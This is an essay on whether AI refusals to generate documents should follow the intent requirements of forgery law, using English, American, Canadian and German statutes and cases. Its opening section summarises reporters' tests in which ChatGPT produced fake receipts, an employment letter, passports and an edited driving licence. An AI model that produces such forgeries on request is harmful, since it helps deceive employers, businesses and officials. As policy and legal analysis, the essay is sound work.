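# Should AI Refusals Follow the Intent Requirements of Forgery Law?

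## What is being asked, and which legal ideas does it depend on?

AI models can produce a convincing receipt, letter, certificate or identity card within seconds. Copying a document is usually legal. Roughly, a copy becomes a forgery when its maker intends someone to take it for genuine and act on it in a way that harms someone, although laws on banknotes and identity documents often don't require this intent. The companies that build the models have to decide which documents the models should refuse to make, and whether a user's stated reason should change that decision.

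The decision comes up very often. People create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). If one in a million were a document that somebody planned to cheat with, there would be 3,000 such documents a week.

Four requests show the range of what a model may have to deal with:

- (A) A user asks for an image of a real state's driving licence in the name of an invented person, and says it is a film prop.
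- (B) A user asks for a restaurant receipt, and says it is for a budgeting class.
- (C) A user asks for a facsimile of an eighteenth-century letter, and says it is for a museum display.
- (D) A user asks for a reference on the letterhead of a named employer, and gives no reason.

The user in Request D may be a manager at that employer who wants a draft to sign, even though the silence makes this request look the worst. Request B could serve expense fraud, although it looks harmless. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that AI has become the most common way to fake receipts for such fraud, replacing templates from dubious websites as the main method. The classroom use is also plausible. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who gave "teaching people about financial literacy" as a legitimate reason to make a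 fake receipt.

Reporters have tried requests close to these. *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (Axios, 2025) describes a test in April 2025 in which ChatGPT produced a receipt for two coffees at a real chain, with the logo after some prompting, and a document showing that Apple had hired someone as a software engineer, with a name and salary. ChatGPT would not replicate a New Jersey driving licence but offered a generic identity card template instead. Another reporter later tested a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, and made more than 100 fraudulent images with little effort, including passports and a licence produced by editing the sample on the Washington, D.C., licensing authority's website. That account appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Each test involved one person using their own prompts,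 so the tests don't show how often such requests succeed, but they do show that a request like A can fail with one version of a product and succeed with the next.

### Refusals, and what a model has to go on

An AI model refuses when it declines all or part of a request, but researchers who count refusals define them differently. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tells its labellers to require an explicit decline. "I can help with writing, but I cannot write fake reviews" counts, while a lecture about fake reviews or a safer alternative offered without a "no" does not. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how models treat requests to get round unjust or absurd rules, judges a response by whether the user could do what they asked for help with after reading it.

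The two tests can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a model responds to request A by drawing a card from an imaginary state, without comment. Under the first test it has not refused, but under the second it has not helped, because the user wanted a real state's licence. The New Jersey answer in the Axios test was a partial refusal under both tests, because the user got a "no" and also a template.

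A refusal policy is the set of rules, training and filters a company uses to decide what its models decline. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the safety document for its September 2026 image model, describes several layers. A language model checks the request against policy before image generation starts, other software screens uploaded pictures, another check looks at the uploaded picture and prompt together for malicious edits, and a last check examines the finished image before the user sees it. The first check can take account of a stated purpose because it is part of the prompt, but the last check can do so only if the company passes along the conversation with the picture.

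The wording of a refusal often reveals little about which layer produced it or why. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by the reason they give. One class is for refusals that cite the model's own rules or safety policies, but its examples also include the bare "I can't help with that." The labellers ignore the phrase "As an AI", which the paper doesn't count as a reason.

The model receives a stated purpose, which is the reason a user gives and which the model usually cannot check. The user's intention is a fact about their mind, and it may differ from the stated purpose. A props department and a seventeen-year-old who wants to get into a bar can both say the image is for a film prop. The user may also change plans after the model makes the image.

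This gap also appears in requests that don't involve documents. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health. Many users reported that models had mistaken their intent for something risky, and they wanted models to ask clarifying questions before refusing. A mental health professional in the study explained that a clinician would naturally ask someone seeking methamphetamine what they hope to get from it. The answer might be that a landlord will waive the rent in exchange for the drug. The professional doubted that a language model could work out reasons of that kind. A model can ask the same question, but the answer it receives is more text from the same person.

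### The vocabulary of criminal law

Lawyers divide most crimes into a conduct element (*actus reus*), which is what the person did and its results, and a mental element (*mens rea*), which is the person's accompanying state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* uses theft as an example. In English law, someone who takes another person's property without consent commits theft only if they act dishonestly and intend to deprive the owner of it permanently. Someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake does not commit theft, because the mental element is missing.

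The *Model Penal Code*, a template that American legal scholars drafted for state legislatures, sets out four grades of mental element, and a variation on request B shows how they differ. Somebody makes a false restaurant receipt for a colleague, the colleague submits it, and their employer pays out money it does not owe. The maker acts purposely (or "intentionally", which means the same in the Code) if that payment is their conscious object, perhaps because they will get half. They act knowingly if they care only about doing a favour but are practically certain that the employer will pay. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will pay, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. They act negligently if the risk never occurs to them when it plainly should have.

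The order matters because proof of a higher grade also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, but not the reverse. If a crime requires purpose, a maker who was only reckless is not guilty of it.

Under the Code, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. So a user who keeps the letter from request D in a drawer, to show a landlord only if the landlord asks for one, would already have the purpose. The Code also counts a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is not. This makes it harder to escape liability by deliberately not finding out.

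Forgery often comes before the harm that makes it worth punishing, so it helps to understand preparatory offences, which are crimes that consist of getting ready for another crime. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, gives the example of laws against possessing burglar's tools. Legislators want fewer burglaries, and they pursue that goal by prohibiting something earlier and more specific. But Sarah Paul, a philosopher writing about criminal attempts, points out that a course of action aimed at a crime can begin in mere thought and continue through bare preparation, and that we do not want to punish every such course of action as soon as it begins. Someone who plans to use a false licence, for example, may so far have only bought a laminator.

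Requiring intent also makes an early-stage offence hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with an imaginary crime of possessing information useful to terrorists. At first, prosecutors must prove that the possessor intended to commit acts of terror. Legislators who find this too difficult might make the accused prove that they had no such intention, or might remove the intent requirement so that possession is enough. Courts mostly see no conflict between this last version and the presumption of innocence, since the prosecution must still prove every remaining element. Some philosophers find that perverse, because the accused ends up with less protection than before. They argue that if legislators meant to punish only would-be terrorists, a court should require proof that the accused is one. Anyone who writes rules about false documents could remove an intent requirement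 in the same way.

Offences without a demanding mental element often leave a way out for people with a good reason, under some phrase such as "without lawful authority or excuse". Authority is permission: a printer who makes driving licences under contract to the state has it. An excuse, in this loose statutory sense, is an acceptable reason for conduct that the offence would otherwise cover, such as a police officer's reason for carrying a seized counterfeit to the evidence room. (Philosophers use the word more narrowly. For them the officer has a justification, and an excuse is for someone who acted wrongly under pressure that would have moved most people.)

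A good reason for making a document may defeat an element of the offence or work as a defence, and the difference matters in practice. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the prosecution must always prove the elements, but a court can convict without deciding whether a defence applied if no evidence of it came up. When nobody knows why the accused made the document, the accused tends to benefit if a good reason would defeat an element, but not if it would only be a defence.

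The last legal idea is the standard of proof, which requires prosecutors to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. English judges now tell jurors that they must be "sure" of guilt. The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium* (2026), a guide for judges on directing juries, used that wording in the example direction in its December 2025 edition. *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) reports survey evidence of a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean absolutely certain, so the standard in practice may be even higher than lawyers intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the strong protections of a criminal trial largely by the consequences of conviction, which include punishment, a criminal record and sometimes the loss of a profession or the vote. A refusal has none of these consequences. A model also has only a few lines of text about something that hasn't happened yet,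 whereas a court hears evidence from both sides about a past event.

### Rules that cover too much or too little

Every rule has a purpose, but the fit is never exact. Schauer's example is a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, whose purpose is safety. An experienced driver doing 70 in a well-kept car on a clear, empty road may be perfectly safe but still breaks the limit. The limit is over-inclusive there, meaning that it catches a case that its purpose gives no reason to catch. It also lets a nervous beginner do 54 in heavy rain, which may well be dangerous. There it is under-inclusive, meaning that it misses a case that its purpose gives reason to catch.

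Enacting the purpose itself, by telling people to drive safely, can leave them unsure what the law requires. Montana for a while had a rule that driving be "reasonable and prudent". Drivers, police officers and judges understood the words so differently that nobody could tell how fast was too fast, and the state's supreme court struck the rule down as too vague. Schauer concludes that some misfit in both directions is unavoidable wherever people govern behaviour by general rules. Misfit alone is therefore a weak objection to any rule. The strength of the objection depends on how much misfit there is, whom it harms, and whether some other rule would do better.

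A company that tells its model never to draw a real state's driving licence has written a rule like a speed limit. The rule is purpose-blind, meaning it gives the same answer whatever purpose the user states or even proves. If the aim is to prevent deception, the rule is over-inclusive, because it blocks request A even when it comes from an honest props department. It also doesn't stop a dishonest version of request D, which asks for a reference rather than a licence.

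### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about whether an AI model should make a fake receipt are often answering different questions. One person may be asking whether the user commits a crime, which depends on the user's conduct and, for most forgery offences, on the user's state of mind. The user knows their own state of mind, and a court may be able to infer it later from what they did with the receipt.

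Whether the AI company commits a crime is a separate question, with its own conduct and mental element. A company can be a defendant, and the Model Penal Code's definition of a "person" includes corporations where relevant, but a customer's guilt does not by itself make the supplier guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of shopkeepers. If sellers were guilty whenever they realised a customer might misuse the goods, anyone who sold kitchen knives would have to risk prosecution or close the shop. A narrower mental element allows them to trade. The comparison fits AI companies somewhat less well. A company that makes 3 billion images a week can be practically certain that some customers will use them to commit fraud, without knowing which ones. Knowing this about customers in general is not obviously the same as knowing it about the person who sent request B.

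Whether the model ought to help is a separate question of good policy, which neither legal answer settles. A company may decline lawful requests, just as a print shop may turn away a job that makes the owner uneasy. It may also be right to help in a case that turns out badly, if nothing in the request gave a reason to expect that. Suppose the user behind request D said nothing about their plan, got the letter, and used it to deceive a landlord. The user has probably committed a crime, but the company very likely has not if it had no inkling of the plan. Whether the model should have written the letter depends on what it could infer at the time, who else sends requests that look the same, and how much a refusal would have harmed those people.

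## What must a person intend for a copy to be a forgery?

The *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* defines the core offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A person commits forgery by making a false instrument, intending that they or someone else will use it to get somebody to accept it as genuine and therefore act, or fail to act, to that person's or anyone else's prejudice. An "instrument" is roughly a document, and "prejudice" is harm of a kind that the Act defines. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

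Forgery can be complete even if nobody loses anything or sees the document. In *Forgery*, a chapter of their criminal law textbook, Ormerod and Laird (2021) report that two academic critics saw no need for a separate offence, except for special cases such as banknotes, because forgery is usually a step towards another crime such as fraud. The Law Commission, the law reform body whose report led to the Act, disagreed because modern life depends on trust in documents. It also had in mind people caught with a stock of forged credit cards or season tickets, whom prosecutors could not convict of attempting any particular crime. Because the offence requires so little to happen, the maker's intention is mainly what separates forgers from everyone else.

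### A document that lies about itself

The Act's definition of an instrument covers any document, formal or informal, and any disc, tape or other device that stores information electronically, so a letter saved on a phone can qualify. The definition doesn't cover information that a computer holds for only a moment. In *Gold and Schifreen* (1988), two hackers had sent signals that made a computer treat them as authorised users. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the computer had never "recorded or stored" the signals. Card and Molloy (2016), in *Forgery and related offences*, take this to mean that the information must last for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it later. A downloaded image would easily pass that test.

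The instrument must also be false, and section 9 gives a closed list of eight ways in which it can be. Most of them concern who made, altered or authorised the document. The others are a false date, place or circumstance of making, and a supposed maker who does not exist. Lawyers sum this up by saying that the document must "tell a lie about itself", so a false statement in its text is not enough. Ormerod and Laird give the example of a job applicant who invents qualifications. An application letter in the applicant's own name that claims them is dishonest but not a forgery, because it comes from the person it appears to come from. The applicant would commit forgery by writing a reference that appears to come from an employer.

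A reference from an invented employer, such as a fictitious "Sir George X", is also false. But a person who goes by an assumed name is not fictitious. In *More* (1987), a man intercepted a cheque, opened a building society account in the payee's name, and later signed a withdrawal form in that name. The House of Lords quashed his forgery conviction because the form appeared to come from the person who had opened the account, and he was that person.

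The hardest cases concern false circumstances. In *Donnelly* (1984), a jeweller signed a valuation of jewellery that did not exist, as part of a plan to defraud insurers. He had written the valuation himself, but the Court of Appeal held that it was false because it purported to follow an examination that never took place. In *Warneford and Gibbs* (1994), the same court held that an employer's reference for somebody who had never worked there was not false, because the lie was about outside facts and not about the making of the document. In 2000, the court ruled that *Warneford* was wrong, in a case about a coach driver who made his tachograph (the device that records driving hours) show a second driver at the wheel. It held that a document is false if certain circumstances had to exist before anyone could properly make it, and they did not exist. *Forgery and Counterfeiting*, the Crown Prosecution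 Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, adopts this test.

Ormerod and Laird think the test is hard to limit. A letter claiming a first-class degree from Cambridge presupposes that someone marked exam scripts, so on this reasoning almost any written lie could become a forgery. They also find it baffling that the court would have treated a handwritten version of the driver's lie differently. Under this test, the reference in request D might be a forgery even if a real employer signed it for a stranger.

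### Two intentions

Most film props and classroom examples of official documents are false in this sense, or close to it. Their makers are not forgers, because forgery under the Act requires an intention both that someone accept the document as genuine and that they therefore act, or fail to act, to someone's prejudice. In *Tobierre* (1986) the trial judge appeared to have told the jury that the first intention was enough, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction.

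A forger must intend both that the document deceive someone and that the deceived person then do something that harms someone. A man who alters his birth certificate so that his friends will think him younger is not guilty of forgery, because he intends the document to deceive them but doesn't intend them to do anything harmful. Someone who sends a bogus party invitation as a joke, an example the Law Commission used, is not guilty either, even though the guest may waste an evening. Ormerod and Laird add that it would be forgery if the sender meant the invitation to get its bearer past a doorman. They leave open whether a burglar who sends one to get a householder out of the house is guilty.

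The maker need not have a particular victim in mind or know how the document will reach anyone. It is enough to intend that another person will use it. But the Act requires intention, so recklessness about what a friend might do with a convincing letter is not enough. The Court of Appeal has also read the definition of prejudice strictly, requiring that the intended act *will* cause the prejudice if it happens, not just that it might.

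### What counts as prejudice

Section 10 limits "prejudice" to a list of specific harms, which excludes embarrassment or a wasted journey even though the ordinary English word could cover them. The most obvious harm on the list is loss of property, even if only temporary. Depriving someone of a chance to earn money or gain a financial advantage also counts, as when someone forges a letter to an employer saying that a rival candidate is dishonest. So does giving somebody a chance to earn money or gain a financial advantage from the person deceived. Card and Molloy's examples are a false degree certificate used to get a job and a false theatre ticket used to get a seat.

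The person deceived may benefit from the deception. Someone who gets a job with a forged reference still intended prejudice as the Act defines it, even if they prove to be worth the salary, because the employer gave them an opportunity to earn.

Prejudice also includes anything a person does because they accepted a false document "in connection with" performing a duty, even if no money is involved. The duty must be a legal one, such as a duty under a contract, and not merely social or moral. The Law Commission wanted this part of the definition to cover forged security passes and forged certificates of competence to drive. It would also cover older cases in which someone forged papers to get a prisoner out of jail or a testimonial to get into the police. The seventeen-year-old who wants to get into a bar with a fake licence takes nobody's property, but the person at the door probably has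 a legal duty to check ages, so a court could find prejudice in that case too.

Under the Act, making a machine respond to a false document as if it were genuine also counts as inducing somebody to accept it, and what the machine then does counts as prejudice. This matters for an expense claim that only software reads. Ormerod and Laird doubt that the provision works as its drafters hoped. They think its wording still requires a person to act at the end of the process, and they find the idea of a machine performing a duty unacceptable. They concede that a court might be persuaded otherwise, because it would be hard to prove that a forger intended a person to act.

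The 1981 Act makes an exception for people who use a false document to obtain what somebody already has to give them. In *Parker* (1910), a man who could not get back a £3 loan sent the borrower a fake War Office letter urging payment. He would not be guilty under the Act, because the borrower had an enforceable duty to pay.

This exception is narrow. Suppose an employee loses the receipt for a genuine business lunch and has an AI model make a replacement. If the employer has to pay only when given a genuine receipt, it has no duty to pay yet, and the exception probably fails, even though the employee may feel that the employer owes the money. The Law Commission made the same point about someone who firmly believes that they are entitled to a driving licence and produces a false certificate of competence to get it. The issuing officer's duty is to refuse a licence without a valid certificate.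 Textbooks disagree about a person who honestly but mistakenly believes that the other side had an enforceable duty to pay. Ormerod and Laird would acquit, while Card and Molloy treat a belief in legal entitlement as irrelevant.

### Good motives do not help

In *Campbell* (1985), a woman believed a friend who claimed to have returned a car to its seller and said the seller could refund her only with a cheque made out in a fictitious name. The woman endorsed the cheque to herself in that name, paid it into her account, withdrew the money and gave it to the friend. Nobody disputed that the friend had duped her and that she thought no one would lose by it. The Court of Appeal still upheld her forgery conviction, because the offence does not require dishonesty. She intended the bank to accept the signature as genuine and to do something it had a duty not to do.

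In forgery law, the purpose that matters is what the maker wants someone to do in reliance on the document. The maker's reason for wanting this matters only if it bears on that purpose. "I need it to help my sister" could be a true and kind reason without being a defense. If the maker truthfully says "It's for a film", that is a defense, because the maker does not want anyone to rely on the document.

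### When the intention has to exist

A person can commit forgery only when making the document. If they have the double intention at that moment, the offence is complete, even if they lose their nerve an hour later and delete the file. Later events matter only as evidence of that intention. If a receipt appears in an expense claim the next morning, for example, that is good evidence of what its maker intended the night before.

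A guilty intention formed after a copy is made does not turn the making into forgery. For example, someone might make a replica of a certificate to hang on a wall, notice how good it is, and only then decide to show it to an employer. Section 3 covers such cases with a separate offence of using a false instrument. The user must know or believe that the instrument is false and must have the same double intention, and the maximum sentence is again ten years. "Use" includes offering a document, handing it over or putting it up for sale. The user need not be the maker, and the maker may be innocent, since a document can be false without being a forgery.

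Card and Molloy illustrate the stages with a false cheque. Making it with the double intention is forgery, carrying it to the bank is a possession offence, and handing it to a clerk there is use. The possession offences apply only to certain kinds of document.

Whether a user commits forgery depends on their intention when the AI model answers, at least if courts treat the person who typed the prompt as the document's maker. They probably would, much as they would treat someone who typed a letter on a word processor. A teacher who asks for a receipt in good faith and submits it as an expense three weeks later commits the offence of use, but had no guilty intention for the model to detect when it made the receipt.

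### Photocopies, paintings and a violin

Ordinary photocopying is not forgery, as Ormerod and Laird note, because the person making the copy intends it to pass as a copy. But section 2 of the 1981 Act makes it a separate offence to copy a document one knows to be false in order to make someone believe that a genuine original exists. The double intention is again required. *Harris* (1966) involved this kind of copying. A man who owed money had a receipt with the creditor's forged signature on it, and he sent the creditor a photocopy. He wanted the creditor to believe that there was a genuine original, not that the photocopy was the original.

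Section 2 does not obviously cover some AI-generated images. A model can produce what looks like a photograph of a crumpled receipt on a restaurant table, but the receipt never existed, so there was no false instrument to copy. A prosecutor would have to argue that the picture is itself a false instrument under section 1. The courts might well accept that argument, judging by *Ondhia* (1998). The defendant in that case made false shipping documents only to fax them, so the person he was deceiving would never see the originals. The Court of Appeal still upheld his forgery convictions for the originals, a decision both textbooks describe as hard to reconcile with the wording of the Act.

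Many things that people call forgeries, such as a fake Stradivarius violin, are not documents. Glanville Williams, a leading scholar of English criminal law, suggested that a thing is not a document if it is meant to have some use apart from conveying information or recording a promise. Under the Law Commission's test, forgery law need protect only things that carry two messages. A cheque carries the message that it is a cheque and an instruction to pay money, while a celebrity's autograph carries only the message that it is genuine.

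Courts have disagreed about how forgery law treats false signatures on paintings. In *Closs* (1857) the court held that a picture with a famous artist's false signature was not a forged document. One of the judges asked where the law would stop if it went beyond writing, and whether a sculpture could be a forgery. In *Douce* (1972), under a statute since replaced, a court ruled on very similar facts that the signature was a document because it conveyed information about the picture. The Law Commission proposed wording meant to confirm *Closs*, but Parliament did not enact it. Card and Molloy apply the two-message test and conclude that signed paintings are not documents. Ormerod and Laird are less sure. They say that if an artist habitually wrote the date and place of painting on the back of the canvas and signed it, that writing would clearly be a document, and they see very little difference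 between it and a signature on the front. A certificate of authenticity is a document on any of these views.

It is similarly unclear whether faking old letters and wills counts as forgery. The Law Commission wanted to exclude documents of purely historical interest, but Parliament did not adopt that proposal either. Ormerod and Laird nevertheless argue that a fake of Shakespeare's will, sold to a collector, falls outside the Act because the buyer wants the piece of paper and does not act on it as a will. Faking one's own father's will to get the inheritance is plainly forgery. Selling the fake Shakespeare will as genuine would still usually be fraud.

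### How other countries draw the line

American states usually call the mental element of forgery "intent to defraud". The Model Penal Code's forgery section, which Pennsylvania enacted in *Forgery and Fraudulent Practices* (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 1972), requires either an intent to defraud or injure anyone, or knowledge that one is facilitating a fraud or injury by someone else. The second alternative covers a person who makes a false receipt purely as a favour to a colleague, knowing that the colleague will submit it. An English prosecutor would also have to persuade the jury that the maker intended the colleague to submit it, which might not be hard on those facts.

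The Pennsylvania offence also covers a wider range of forgeries. A "writing" includes badges, trademarks, electronic signatures and other symbols of value or identification. In *Smith* (1858), by contrast, an English court held that imitations of a well-known brand's baking powder wrappers were not documents. Pennsylvania also expressly covers a writing that purports "to be a copy of an original when no such original existed", which fits the photograph of the imaginary receipt. The type of document affects the punishment but not the required state of mind. Forging government-issued instruments is a more serious felony than forging a contract, and forging a document that affects no legal relations is a misdemeanour.

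Canadian law requires less. Section 366 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2010) requires the maker to know that the document is false and to intend one of two things. The first is that someone use or act on the document as genuine to anyone's prejudice. The second is that a person be induced, by believing it genuine, "to do or to refrain from doing anything". Because the second does not mention prejudice, the joker with the bogus party invitation could be guilty of forgery, since the guest is meant to turn up. Altering the birth certificate still seems not to be forgery if the friends are only meant to believe it. An offence this broad would also cover officials who make false papers for undercover police, but the section exempts people who make a false document in good faith at the request of the police, the armed forces or a government department.

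German law requires an intention to deceive in a particular setting. Section 267 of the *German Criminal Code (StGB)* (2019), in an English extract published by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal returning officer, punishes anyone who makes, falsifies or uses a counterfeit document "for the purpose of deception in legal commerce". Deceiving friends about one's age presumably falls outside legal commerce. The section does not require an intention to cause loss. It also treats making and using as a single offence, so a person who decides only later to pass off an innocent copy falls under the same section as a person who planned it from the start.

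These laws would give different results for the party invitation and perhaps for the favour for a colleague. The honest props department and the budgeting teacher would not be guilty of the core forgery offence under any of them.

### The new digital forgery laws

Since 2025 several American states have created offences with names such as "digital forgery". Most concern faces and voices and have little to do with documents. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) covers a computer-generated likeness of "an actual and identifiable individual", or a recording of such a person's voice, if it is likely to deceive a reasonable person. It does not cover a fake receipt or a licence with an invented face. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025) is similar.

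These laws still require a bad purpose. Pennsylvania requires an intent to defraud or injure, or "knowledge and intent" that one is facilitating someone else's fraud or injury. This is stricter than its ordinary forgery law, under which knowledge alone is enough. Washington accepts an intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or any other unlawful purpose. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Establishing the Crime of Digital Defrauding* (2026), in force since October 2026, requires an intent to cause financial injury. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research (2026), the offence is a form of larceny, with penalties that depend on the value of the property taken. The National Notary Association's *RI House Bill 8060* (2026) summarises Rhode Island's law as applying to likenesses presented as genuine to facilitate fraud.

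All four do relax the mental element on a different point, requiring only that the defendant should have known the likeness was fake. That is close to a negligence standard, but it applies only to the falsity of the picture or recording. A person who carelessly passes on a fake video, with no wish to cheat or hurt anyone, is still not guilty.

The timing of the crime also differs from ordinary forgery. In Pennsylvania and Connecticut a person must both create the likeness and distribute it, and in Washington the offence lies in distributing it, so making a fake without distributing it is not a crime under these laws. Pennsylvania and Connecticut also give a defence to people who took reasonable steps to warn viewers that the likeness was not genuine. Washington's law protects uses in art, education, news and satire. In civil law, a later Washington act, sponsored by Sen. Matt Boehnke and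 dated 2026, takes a different approach by making it a violation of someone's personality rights to use their forged digital likeness without their consent.

The exceptions for technology companies vary more than the offences do. Pennsylvania exempts any provider or developer of technology used to create the likeness. Connecticut protects online services that create content at another person's request, unless they knew that the user was breaking this law. Washington protects online services from liability for content "provided by another person", which may not include a picture generated by the company's own model.

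The law with most bearing on receipts and references is the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 8* (2026), in force since October 2026. The statute makes it a felony to use AI knowingly, wilfully and with fraudulent intent to "create or distribute false records" in order to harm someone, obtain personal information or gain a benefit. As in ordinary forgery, creating the record with that intent is enough. Although the statute was written with AI in mind, it still relies on the user's intent to distinguish the crime from a harmless picture. A case with one victim carries up to five years in prison.

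### The four requests

Under the English core offence, each of the four requests could come from an innocent person or a forger, and the model might produce the same document for both.

(A) The driving licence is false because it appears to come from a licensing authority that did not issue it, not because the name on it is invented. If the user is making a film, they do not intend anyone to rely on the card as genuine, so making it is not forgery. It is forgery if they intend to use the card as identification at a bar or a bank. Making the card for a film may still break separate laws on identity documents.

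A fake receipt made for teaching a budgeting class is not a forgery, even if it carries a real restaurant's name and logo. If the user plans to claim the money from an employer, they commit forgery when they make the receipt, before they fill in the claim form. A user who teaches the class and later claims the money with the leftover receipt is guilty of using a false document.

(C) The museum's facsimile is also lawful. It would be lawful even if the curator forgot the label and visitors took it for the real letter, because admiring a letter is not prejudice. Selling it to a collector as an original would be fraud. Whether it would also be forgery depends on whether a court accepts the argument about Shakespeare's will. A user who wanted the letter as evidence in a dispute over who owns a house would have a much weaker defence, because the user would intend the court to act on what the letter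 says.

In the job reference example, the innocent user is innocent for a different reason than in the others. The manager who wants a draft to sign intends someone to accept the letter as genuine and hire the applicant because of it, but the letter is genuine, because the employer authorises it. An applicant who writes the same letter without the employer's knowledge commits forgery, even if every word about their work is true and the employer would have signed it if asked.

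## When does the law forbid a copy whatever its purpose?

A props department that makes a convincing driving licence for a film lacks the intent that forgery requires, but in the United States it may still commit a federal crime. Some offences covering money, government identity papers and a few other documents apply even if the maker never meant to deceive anyone. Some of these offences depend on form rules, which govern the visible features of a copy, such as its size or colour. Others forbid the copy unless the maker has permission or, in some cases, an excuse a court will accept.

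### Pictures of money

The American ban on copying money dates from the Civil War, when the government issued large amounts of debt and paper money, and counterfeiting surged. Section 474 of Title 18, the federal criminal code, made it a crime, whatever the purpose, to print or photograph anything in the likeness of all or part of a federal note or bond. Congress made no exception for paper money for almost a century, although the Treasury made a practice of giving special permission to people with respectable reasons.

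In 1958 Congress made that practice a statutory exemption, section 504. A picture of money had to be for "philatelic, numismatic, educational, historical, or newsworthy purposes" (the first two refer to collecting stamps and money), and it had to appear in an article, book, journal, newspaper or album. It also had to be black and white, and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the length and width of the original. The printer had to destroy the negatives and plates after their last use.

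The magazine publisher Time, Inc. had trouble with these rules from 1965 onwards. The Secret Service, which enforces the counterfeiting laws, gave it inconsistent accounts of what it could print. Agents once told Time that it could never use a photograph of money, because the exemption mentioned only "illustrations". Another time they said that a picture had to come with information about the particular note shown. In February 1981, the cover of *Sports Illustrated* showed $100 bills pouring into a basketball hoop, for a story about bribery in amateur basketball. The bills were a third of their real size, which met the size rule, but they were in colour. An agent told Time that the Secret Service would have to seize the plates, and asked for the printers' names. Ten days later Time sued, and a district court held both sections unconstitutional.

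In *Regan v. Time* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the purpose condition but upheld the size and colour rules. The First Amendment allows the government to regulate the time, place or manner of speech if the regulation does not depend on the content of the speech, serves a significant government interest, and leaves people other good ways to communicate. The purpose condition depended on content because officials would have to look at the message of a banknote picture to decide whether it was newsworthy or educational, and would then allow or forbid the picture on that basis.

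The government's lawyers defended the condition by arguing that the listed purposes were only examples. Justice White, who wrote the main opinion, replied that this would not save the condition. If any purpose was enough, the condition meant nothing, because every photograph has some purpose. If the purpose had to resemble those on the list, officials would still be judging messages.

Officials can apply a size or colour rule without considering the message, and White compared these rules to limits on a loudspeaker's volume. The size rule stops a picture from fooling an inattentive person. White defended the colour rule by arguing that more colour work would give counterfeiters more chances to get useful materials, and an innocent explanation for having them. Colour printing at the time needed several negatives and plates, while black and white needed only one of each.

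Eight of the nine justices agreed that the purpose condition was unconstitutional. Justice Stevens alone would have kept it, by reading it broadly enough to cover any use of the image to convey information or an idea. The size and colour rules survived by five votes to four. The four dissenters would have struck down the whole exemption because they thought Congress would never have enacted it without the purpose condition, not because they held such rules unconstitutional in themselves.

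As a result, purpose stopped mattering. A magazine could print a small black-and-white banknote for a trivial reason, but could not print a full-size one in colour even for an excellent reason. Congress later let the Treasury relax the colour rule. Treasury regulations now allow one-sided colour pictures of American notes within the old size limits, provided the maker destroys or deletes the plates and image files after their last use.

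A size rule works better for a magazine than for an image file. Stevens remarked that such a rule is "meaningless, or always met," for a photographic negative, because the negative's size does not determine the size of the prints. The same is true of an AI-generated image file, which has no definite size until someone prints it.

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so *Regan* does not stop an AI company from asking why a user wants a picture of a banknote and refusing if the answer is unconvincing. The Court objected to the purpose condition because it let officials decide which messages deserved a picture, not because purposes are hard to verify. The case therefore gives a company little reason to ignore what users say they want an image for.

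### Identity documents in the United States

The U.S. Code is stricter about identity documents. Section 1028(a)(1) of Title 18 punishes anyone who "knowingly and without lawful authority produces" an identification document or a false one. The Ninth Circuit's *Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, lists three things prosecutors must prove, none of which is an intent to defraud: the defendant knowingly produced the document, the defendant lacked lawful authority, and there was a link to federal power. That link exists if, for example, the document appeared to come from the United States or making it affected commerce between states.

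Congress evidently knew how to require such an intent, because other parts of the same section do. Possessing five or more false identity documents is a crime under section 1028(a)(3) only if the possessor intends to use or transfer them unlawfully. Possessing a single one is a crime under section 1028(a)(4) only if the possessor intends it to be used to defraud the United States. Producing a false driving licence or birth certificate carries up to 15 years in prison, five more than the English maximum for forgery.

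Section 1028(a)(1) still requires the maker to know the relevant facts, such as that a document is false. *Culpable States Of Mind*, a page from the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors, applies the Model Penal Code's test to people who avoid finding out. The knowledge requirement protects a clerk whom an applicant has tricked into issuing a licence, but not a props department that knows its licence is not real.

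Under the statute, a "false identification document" must be of a type commonly accepted as identification, and it must appear to come from the United States, a state, a local or foreign government, or an international body. It must also either not come from a government or be a genuine document that somebody altered in order to deceive. The licence in request A fits this definition if it looks convincing, even though the name on it is invented. If the user orders it from an AI service in another state, the link to commerce probably exists too, since the statute expressly includes "the transfer of a document by electronic means". It is less certain whether a picture on a screen is already a "document", although that phrase suggests that it can be.

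A good reason does not give the user lawful authority either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Critical Nonjurisdictional Terms* explains lawful authority as authority to make or issue identity documents under a statute or regulation, or under a contract based on one. Even a printer with such a contract could lose the protection by planning to deliver a card to someone not authorised to receive it. The section exempts authorised police and intelligence work, but not films, classes or art.

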